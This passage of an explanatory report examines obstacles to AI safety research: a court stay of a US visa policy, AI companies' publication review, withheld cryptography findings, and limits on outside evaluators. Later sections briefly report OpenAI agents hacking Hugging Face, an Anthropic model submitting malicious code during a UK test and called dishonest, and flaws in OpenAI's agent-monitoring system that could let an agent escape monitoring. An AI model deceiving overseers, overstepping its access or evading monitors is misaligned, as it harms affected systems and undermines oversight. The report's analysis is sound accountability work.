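When the judge asked how the people named in December fitted that description, Lindsey replied that he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five. He could have made a better case about HateAid, which is a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, designated to report content that may be illegal in Europe. Ballon also sits on an advisory council to the German regulator. Those are formal roles in a foreign enforcement system, although reporting a post is different from ordering its removal. No comparable role appears in the accounts of Ahmed's or Melford's work.

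The department's own research also weakened its argument. According to a Washington Post article cited in the ruling, officials had examined whether EU member states were abusing the Digital Services Act to censor online content and found no evidence that they were.

### What the court suspended

On 14 July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the entire policy, for both visas and deportations, until the case ends. He used a stay under the Administrative Procedure Act, which temporarily removes a policy's legal force without giving officials a direct order.

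Because Boasberg issued a stay rather than an injunction, his order covers every foreigner whom the policy could affect, including researchers who don't belong to the coalition. The government wanted relief limited to the coalition's members. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court had stopped lower courts from issuing injunctions that protect people outside a lawsuit, but in June 2026 the appeals court for Washington, D.C., had ruled that stays of agency policies are a different remedy.

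The ruling did not grant anyone a visa. Judge Boasberg did not decide whether the government may exclude or deport any of the five people named in December. Officials can still act against a foreigner on grounds unrelated to protected speech, so the ruling may not reassure researchers who expect them to find such grounds. Boasberg also refused, for the time being, to issue an order against retaliation towards members who had helped with the suit, because he found no concrete threat of retaliation while the policy was suspended.

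Before reaching the free-speech claim, Judge Boasberg had to decide whether the coalition could sue. Government lawyers said any harm came from its members' own choices to withdraw. Boasberg replied that Rubio had told people in the field to "reverse course" and some had done so. The lawyers also cited laws that send disputes over individual visas and deportations to other tribunals. Boasberg noted that the coalition holds no visa, so it could never bring such a case. Its members could not easily raise the issue there either, because they were keeping quiet to avoid deportation proceedings.

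To have the whole policy suspended, the coalition had to show that the policy's unconstitutional uses were probably substantial compared with its legitimate ones, a test from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Boasberg found the action against the Brazilian justice plausibly legitimate and called Breton "at most a closer case". He weighed these against the bans on private researchers and campaigners, and against the cable's standing instruction to screen every covered applicant for work in the listed fields. He found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows, because foreigners who wanted platforms to remove less content had no comparable reason to worry.

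The government wanted Boasberg to apply the much more lenient test that courts use for visa refusals, which requires only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. He thought the policy would probably fail that test too, because officials cannot turn private speech into foreign censorship by calling it that. He also distinguished the case from *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travellers from several countries. That ban was neutral on its face and followed a worldwide review of how governments shared information, but no similar review preceded the visa policy.

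A higher court could weigh the policy's good uses against its bad ones differently. Boasberg gave the cable great weight but had to rely on press accounts of its wording, and his ruling does not include the number of applicants refused under the cable. Appeal judges might also give more weight to the government's traditional freedom to decide whom it admits. Boasberg did not rule on the coalition's claims that the policy is too vague and that Rubio's threats were coercive.

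The Knight Institute's list of filings, which runs to 4 November 2026, shows no appeal by the government. In August the coalition asked Boasberg to clarify what the stay covers. He granted part of that request on 1 October and ruled on 4 November that a disputed "paragraph 8" also falls within the stay. The suit continues. The government had asked Boasberg in May to dismiss it, arguing that the coalition had suffered no injury, according to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026). The July ruling rejected that argument, at least for temporary relief.

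### Barriers that apply to every subject

Many foreign researchers face visa obstacles unrelated to what they study. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. The fee was the same for an engineer who makes AI models more capable and one who tests them for dangers. It could still reduce safety research, since universities and small non-profits are less able to afford it than large AI companies. But it gives researchers no reason to change topic or soften a conclusion, since neither would lower the fee.

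H-1B applicants in every field must make their social media profiles public, but the rule is less neutral in practice. It came one day after the cable, and it gives consular officers more places to look for the work that the cable listed. An applicant who knows about both has a reason to delete posts about misinformation, or never to write them.

In January 2026, US authorities refused to let Zifan Wang, a researcher at Meta, re-enter the country on an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. No public evidence links the refusal to Wang's research, and an outsider can infer little from a single refusal. In Ahmed's case, by contrast, a signed memo lists the activities officials objected to, and an under secretary discussed them in public. A link to Wang's research would be more likely if a refusal notice cited the 3C power, if an officer had asked about particular papers, or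 if figures showed that the authorities turn back AI safety researchers more often than other engineers with the same kind of visa.

Without such evidence, it would be wrong to count Wang among researchers punished for their findings. Colleagues may still take the refusal as a warning, because they can't rule out retaliation. Some could avoid foreign travel as a result, even if the authorities had an ordinary administrative reason for the refusal.

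### Researchers on catastrophic risk

The policy has had little visible effect on people who study catastrophic risks from AI. Neither the July ruling nor the accounts of Members A to E mention a researcher in that field, and the cable does not list the field.

Some jobs at AI companies are closer to those on the cable's list, which includes "trust and safety" and compliance. A company may use the title "trust and safety" for staff who stop a chatbot from producing abuse or fraud, and may employ a compliance team to meet its obligations under European law. A consular officer would still have had to conclude that the applicant was responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected expression in the United States. That is hard to argue about a test for biological weapons knowledge but easier to argue about rules on what a chatbot may say about elections or vaccines, especially for officials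 who already regard moderating such subjects as censorship.

For most foreign researchers on catastrophic risk, general visa barriers probably matter more than restrictions that target people for their work. Fees, delays and unexplained refusals can keep them out of the United States or away from conferences abroad, but there is no public sign that the government has used visas to punish anyone for warning of an AI catastrophe.

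## How do AI companies decide which research findings to publish?

Scientists at large AI companies generally need their employer's approval to publish. In this process, called publication review, the company can ask for changes to a paper, delay it or refuse to release it. Publication review probably affects research on catastrophic risk more than grants or visas do, but the best-documented disputes are about bias, the economic effects of AI and comparisons between rival products.

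### Who reads a paper and what they can ask for

Google's process is the best known, because Reuters obtained internal web pages and correspondence about it in 2020. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carries the Reuters investigation, describes a standard review that checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020, according to three employees, Google added another review for "sensitive topics". Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as facial analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google listed dozens of these topics, including bias in its own services, self-driving vehicles, the oil industry, China and COVID-19.

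The people who review a paper before publication have different concerns. A lawyer may object to a sentence that a court could treat as an admission, and a communications officer to one that a journalist could quote. Product managers know whether a paper describes their product correctly, but they also want to protect sales. Security staff can spot details that would help an attacker. A paper that satisfies one reviewer may not satisfy the next, so each additional reviewer makes delay more likely.

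The timing of a company's review also matters. If reviewers see a finished paper, a refusal blocks only that paper. There is also a draft to compare with any published version, and coauthors outside the company may hold a copy. If researchers must consult lawyers before starting a study, they may never begin it, and the only trace is a conversation. Such early consultation can discourage research on a whole topic.

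Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about the systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the "real challenges". The draft had included concerns about disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". They also removed every reference to Google's products. Reuters saw a draft, so the change in content is well established. It is less clear how much of the change the reviewers demanded, because authors asked for a positive tone may cut more than they were told to.

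A source told Reuters that reviewers had the authors soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate in a paper on understanding foreign languages. A third study showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. Google published the finding, but the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

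Google had a reasonable argument for that cut, because computer scientists have no special authority on European law. But *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports a broader complaint about what was probably the same paper. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, wrote in an internal email that the company's lawyers had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology. He likened their intervention to "Big Brother stepping in".

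### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

In December 2020, Google's attempt to stop a paper became public. Timnit Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and several others. The paper dealt with present harms from large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, and contained no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the risks the paper drew from earlier studies. Training the models used a lot of energy, and the training data was too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist language. The models also drew research effort away from other approaches, and their fluent text could easily deceive people. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its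 search engine used its own language model, BERT.

According to Simonite, the paper passed Google's internal review and was submitted to a conference. In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru a week to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. Kacholia said that product leaders and others at Google had found the work unacceptable. Gebru's manager received a list of objections and was told to read it to her but not send it. As Gebru recalls, the list offered no specific edits. The objections were that the paper treated some topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture.

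Gebru answered with a six-page defence, then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for the future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day, she emailed an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia refused the terms the next day and ended Gebru's employment at once, partly because of that email.

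Google says that Gebru resigned. In an email to staff quoted by VentureBeat, Jeff Dean, head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company respected her decision to leave. Dean also criticised the paper and its handling. It was shared only a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and was submitted before they could comment, according to AI News (2021). A "cross-functional team" then found that the paper left out research showing that some of the problems had been partly solved, Fortune (2020) reports.

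Other researchers found these reasons odd. The draft had 128 references, and Bender told MIT Technology Review she was open to adding more. Simonite notes that Dean's complaint about energy use applied to one of the paper's eight sections. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

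The two sides agree that somebody at Google approved the submission and that Gebru set conditions for staying. They disagree about whether the approval was valid and whether her conditions amounted to a resignation. Google's case against the paper itself is weak, because missing references and a late submission normally lead to a revision, and Gebru had asked how to revise. Google's alternative demand, that its employees' names be removed, would have separated the company from the paper's message without fixing the citations.

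Even so, no public document shows who made the decision or why. Simonite reports that some of Gebru's colleagues suspected a turf war with other Google teams working on responsible AI. According to Google, managers held back their feedback because they feared Gebru would circulate it inside the company. Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the "sensitive topics" review.

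Some effects on other researchers were immediate. Bender asked MIT Technology Review not to name the Google coauthors, for fear of repercussions, and worried about "a chilling effect" on the field. Google later promised its researchers firmer guidance. A source at the company told Simonite this meant that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

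### Google DeepMind's embargo

In 2023 Google merged Google Brain, the laboratory where Gebru had worked, with its London-based AI company DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Two years later the *Financial Times* reported on the combined laboratory's publication rules after speaking to seven current and former research scientists. They said tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, had to wait six months. Two people said researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

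Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that contained innovations competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. Managers also blocked work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because they did not want to appear "hostile", according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those companies.

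The rule on innovations is ordinary commercial secrecy. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the basis of modern language models, and competitors built large businesses on it. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing that work today. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she doubted DeepMind would now share something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The loss she describes is mainly to scientific progress. Someone worried about catastrophic risk might even welcome the secrecy if it slows the spread of methods for building more powerful models.

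The reluctance to publish poor results for Gemini is harder to defend. Customers, regulators and other safety researchers need to know where a model performs badly, and competitors can seldom learn how to build anything from a comparison. Six months is also a long wait in this industry, and the company may have replaced the model by the time a comparison appears.

A company that only wanted to look good would have had reason to publish the blocked papers on its rivals' weaknesses. Managers may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing research on their own company's weaknesses. If each company holds back what it knows about the other's flaws, both avoid embarrassment and the public learns less about either.

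DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily quotes an anonymous researcher who called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and reports that some staff left over the rules. Researchers who want a publication record have a reason to avoid subjects that reviewers are likely to block, even if nobody tells them to.

### OpenAI's economists and policy researchers

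In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become more guarded about economic research with negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), insiders said the company preferred to highlight positive results. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left that September. In a farewell message, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team left.

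The team worked under OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. He reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This put economists under an executive responsible for the company's relations with governments and the public, which created a conflict of interest whether or not Lehane ever intervened in a paper.

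OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that OpenAI was "an actor in the world" and that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes of its technology. Kwon might have meant that researchers should offer remedies along with bad news, or that they should hold back bad news until the company had a remedy.

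Friedlander's point about expansion doesn't answer the allegation, because a larger team can still release a biased selection of its work. Suppose the company's economists complete ten equally sound studies, six finding benefits and four finding harms. If the company publishes all six favourable studies and two of the others, 75% of the published studies will be favourable, compared with 60% of those completed. Readers can therefore get the wrong impression even if every published paper is accurate. But the accounts of the OpenAI dispute don't identify any study that the company refused to publish, so nobody outside can calculate such a difference.

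Companies can also benefit from bad news, so their negative findings need as much scrutiny as their positive ones. eWeek contrasts OpenAI with its competitor Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation in its own favour.

Miles Brundage, whose work was closer to the study of catastrophic risk, had complained about publication limits a year earlier. He advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it was hard to publish on every topic important to him. He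 thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but he wrote that the limits had "become too much" for him.

Brundage is a credible witness because he was not simply hostile to review or to his employer. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he still recommended working at OpenAI, and that the company offered to support his later research with money, computing credits and early access to models. He did not say that OpenAI had refused a specific warning. His other reasons for leaving included wanting to be less biased and the fact that people often dismiss industry's urgent claims about AI as hype.

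Researchers can also face pressure after they publish. Meyer recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for coauthoring a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner's position gave her more protection than most researchers have. An employee who heard about the incident could reasonably conclude that they could still face pressure over a paper after it was formally approved.

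### The case for review

A company has good reasons to review its employees' papers before publication. The papers may contain trade secrets, users' private data or mistakes, and readers may take an employee's opinion for the company's position. Dean argued that Google's review should match the rigour of academic journals. Internal experts can catch errors that outsiders would miss, particularly about how a product works. But journal reviewers are supposed to have no stake in the subject of a paper, and a product manager reviewing a study of their own product does have one. Internal accuracy checks are therefore more convincing when they produce written corrections that the authors can answer.

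Security gives companies a stronger reason to delay publication. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a weakness tells the people who can fix it and gives them time to do so before publishing. A method of attack or a recipe for a pathogen can be an information hazard, which is true information whose spread creates risk. The researcher may then have to withhold the method for much longer, or permanently.

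A company that discovers a weakness in a system has to weigh how long each publication choice would leave users exposed to attack. Suppose users need 18 months to replace the system, and hostile researchers would find the weakness on their own in 12. If the company publishes the method of attack immediately, users are exposed for all 18 months. If it publishes nothing, nobody starts replacing the system, and users are exposed from month 12 onwards. If it announces only that the system is weak, users can start replacing it immediately and are exposed for six months, or not at all if attackers would need 18 months or longer to find the weakness. However, attackers may find it sooner after such a warning, because they would know there is something to find.

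### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography protects messages, websites and bank transfers with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in this mathematics. The clearest change that year in how AI companies publish research was in how they handled these findings.

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes attacks that researchers found using its model Claude Mythos Preview. The most serious was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack cut the estimated effort needed to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day from a US government competition to set new standards, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Publication carried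 little risk because no system in use was affected, and it came before HAWK could become a standard.

Anthropic took more care in November with results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newest security standards. It sent its work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers two weeks later, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that the outside experts found the new attack would take more computation than existing attacks on those standards. Before the papers came out, rumours spread that AI had broken internet encryption. Knodel blames commentators who would not wait for the disclosure, but the delay also contributed to the rumours, even though it was short and had a good reason.

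The companies withheld a separate set of findings that affected cryptography already in use. On 2 December three US government bodies announced that AI discoveries had weakened some current systems but had not created an immediate, widespread threat. They did not identify the systems or the discoveries. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

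The joint statement fits the warning-only option in the model. Users can replace a vulnerable system without knowing how the attack works, because newer standards rest on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned. According to a timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they were moving away from P-256, a widely used component of current encryption. Such announcements help users but may also give attackers a hint about where to look.

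The public has some evidence beyond the companies' word that the findings are serious. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said there had been a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He also said there was no immediate danger.

Withholding the methods is easier to justify than withholding the dates. A method could let an attacker skip months of work. Dates might reveal something about the pace of the companies' research, but they would also let outsiders check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies have not said when, if ever, they will release either.

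The US government may have wanted more than a delay in publication. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics describes a narrower request, for small, tightly defined teams to continue the work in close coordination with the agency. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions. It protects American communications but also collects intelligence by breaking other countries' codes, so it can have reasons for secrecy beyond protecting the public.

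The companies did not announce a pause. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser supported careful disclosure, so her argument against stopping research does not rule out withholding a dangerous method. In the model, a pause would not increase T, the time that hostile researchers need, but it would prevent defenders from learning that they need to prepare defenses.

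That argument depends on how many others could make the discovery. If only two American companies had sufficiently capable models, a pause might gain useful time. The companies stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. They are probably right that a lead will not last, although they also have a commercial interest in continuing. Confining the work to a small team is also risky, because fewer people can check whether the results are correct or whether the secrecy is still necessary.

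### When companies publish embarrassing results

AI companies also publish findings that make them look bad. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic also found that two other OpenAI models were more vulnerable to misuse. Former DeepMind researchers said their managers were reluctant to release this type of comparison.

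In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the hack as inadvertent. Anthropic went further in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, calling the conduct of one of its models "a severe form of dishonesty" after the model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British government test. Even Google, despite its edits, published the study showing that language models could leak personal data.

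These publications show that companies do not suppress every unflattering finding, but they are weaker evidence that companies usually release such findings. Hugging Face and the British testers already knew about the incidents, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not have kept them secret and had reason to give their own accounts. Anthropic's praise for o3 is stronger evidence because it gave customers a reason to prefer a competitor, although OpenAI was a partner in the exercise and would have noticed if Anthropic had published nothing.

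Admitting a fault may also help a company persuade regulators and customers that it is responsible, particularly if it can say it has corrected the fault. A dangerous discovery can also show how capable the company's model is. The attack on HAWK was bad news for HAWK's designers but an impressive result for Anthropic. The hardest findings to publish are probably those that nobody outside the company knows about and that would reduce sales, delay a product or create legal liability.

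### Telling protection from self-interest

Four tests can help to distinguish a company that is protecting the public from one that is protecting itself:

- **Who decides?** A decision is easier to trust if it comes from people with relevant expertise and no stake in the product, and if the researcher can see their reasons and appeal.
- **Does the company disclose that it is withholding something?** It can usually say that a finding exists, and why it is keeping part of it back, without revealing a dangerous detail.
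- **Does the withholding end?** A delay for repairs should have a date or a condition, such as the replacement of a vulnerable system.
- **Do favourable results get the same treatment?** A rule against revealing product details should also hold back details that make the product look good.

| Case | Who decided | Disclosure | End point | Treatment of favourable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper, 2020 | Product leaders and others whom Google did not name | Only after Gebru went public | None; the conference accepted the paper anyway | Google asked other authors for a "positive tone" |
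| DeepMind's rules, 2025 | Several members of staff | Through former and current staff; DeepMind then confirmed a change | Six months for "strategic" papers; none for blocked ones | More reluctance over papers that put Gemini in a poor light, but papers on rivals' flaws blocked too |
| OpenAI's economic research, 2025 | Unclear; the team's head reported to the global affairs chief | The company denies suppressing research | Unknown | Insiders allege a preference for positive findings |
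| Weaknesses in current cryptography, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Yes, within a few months of the discoveries | None announced | Methods withheld even though they would show off the models' abilities |

The cryptography case does best because the companies told the public what it needed to do and gave up some publicity for their models, but it still falls short on the third test. Eurasia Review proposes that independent groups issue short, dated updates that separate what they know from what must stay confidential. These groups could also tell the public when the reason for secrecy no longer applies, which the companies might be slow to do.

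A company can fail one of these tests for a good reason. Announcing that a finding exists may be dangerous if it points attackers to a target they hadn't considered, and some methods for making weapons should never be published. In those cases, who decides whether to publish matters most, because the public has no other protection against a false claim of danger. The same applies when a company demands redactions in an outside evaluator's report.

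Outsiders can rarely apply the fourth test, since they would have to compare the papers a company released with those it held back. A company could help without releasing the withheld papers by publishing each year how many papers its reviewers approved, changed, delayed and refused, along with the reasons and whether the findings favoured the company. Someone independent would need to check these figures against the drafts, because reviewers could otherwise record an embarrassing paper as a security risk.

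## How freely can outside evaluators report what they find inside AI companies?

Outsiders can check a company's claims about its safety work only as far as the company gives them access. Anyone with an account can test an AI model that is already on sale. But an outside evaluator has to sign an agreement to test a model before its release, read the records of how it behaves inside the company, or question the people who trained it. The agreement also governs what the evaluator may publish. The evaluators with the most access so far study catastrophic risk, mainly the danger that people will lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

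In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published companies' answers to a survey about their terms for outside evaluators. According to answers that appear to be OpenAI's, evaluators could publish freely about a model that was already public, but results from testing before release fell under a confidentiality agreement or needed prior approval. OpenAI also had the final say over its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

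Those limits matter more when companies keep their best models to themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models refute the argument that progress has not sped up. Someone who looks only at the public models can still make that argument, apart from one jump.

Access also restricts what evaluators can say in ordinary conversation. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI agents for several leading companies, tells its staff not to comment on AI developers on the basis of non-public information. They may compare published results, but outside official communications they should avoid remarks such as "no lab is close to being able to do this". Only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename. New employees practise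 answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR adopted these rules because companies would not share secrets with an organisation that leaked them. But an evaluator who knows that a public claim about a company is wrong may be unable to correct it, even though less informed critics can comment freely.

### The terms of five assessments

A company can block a report's conclusions if the report needs its approval. If it can only redact the report, it has to leave the conclusions in place but may remove the evidence for them. Redaction misleads readers less if the evaluator can tell them that material was removed and whether it was important.

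METR has worked under several versions of these terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. That summer, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot review of OpenAI's agent-monitoring system by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, agreed terms with OpenAI that the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

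| Assessment | Access | Control over the published text | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | What readers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning; information on how staff used and monitored them | METR wrote it without company approval; each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Yes; METR did so only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions | Some supporting details |
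| Inquiry into the Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Three researchers, six days on site; no use of the main model involved | The investigators wrote it; critics say OpenAI could redact it | Unclear from press accounts | Tests on the main model |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI, 21 July–11 August 2026 | One researcher from each group; internal code, documents and some technical staff | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Not independently | Most of a 61-page private report |
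| METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Data on training, computing and unreleased models; staff interviews | METR controlled its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Yes, including whether they mattered to the findings | Much of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Apollo will write two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect its conclusions | Not yet known |

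METR had more freedom in the May report than under earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But it accepted tighter limits in the OpenAI pilot a few months later. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the monitoring system and gave OpenAI their full account. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

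OpenAI had good reason to keep the details private, since an agent or attacker could use them to escape monitoring. It is less clear why METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that material had been redacted. Saying so would not help an attacker, and without that disclosure, readers cannot tell how much the evaluators themselves chose to leave out of the summary. Both groups said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

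In the Hugging Face inquiry, limits on time and scope may have mattered more than editing. OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site, then invited them back twice. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. They also could not run tests on the main model involved, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. Critics complained that the inquiry covered only one week of activity by the agents under investigation. Readers may never notice what such limits kept out of a report, whereas a redaction can leave a visible gap.

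Apollo has stronger rights over redactions than METR and Redwood had in the pilot, but its agreement limits what it can report from conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, for example from records, or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken, but it also lets the company block publication of facts that only its employees know.

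OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to raise a concern without the company's knowledge would therefore have little reason to go to Apollo. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally.

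### What Anthropic redacted

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also concluded that AI itself probably explained most of the increase. This matters because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors.

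METR explained at the start of its report that Anthropic could not block these conclusions but had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. The report appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had told it to withhold.

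The missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. Bottlenecks are limits, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR reported seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months. It also said that it was not confident in its current assessment, and that its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can see few of those details, so they have little basis for judging the assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

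Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on dangerous capabilities, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons, he said, and planned to publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks. He did not say whether that analysis would include any of the redacted evidence.

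The safety reason is plausible, because a method for faster AI research would be useful to any competitor. But it would justify the same redactions as the commercial reason, so outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a given cut. There is no clear sign that Anthropic was hiding bad news, and it let METR publish a conclusion that alarmed many readers. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. The redacted evidence may not have pointed to one conclusion, since METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

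Some useful figures remained public, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports:

- Since October 2025, the models' scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.
- Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI.
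- METR gave codenames for three unreleased models and the months in which their training ended.

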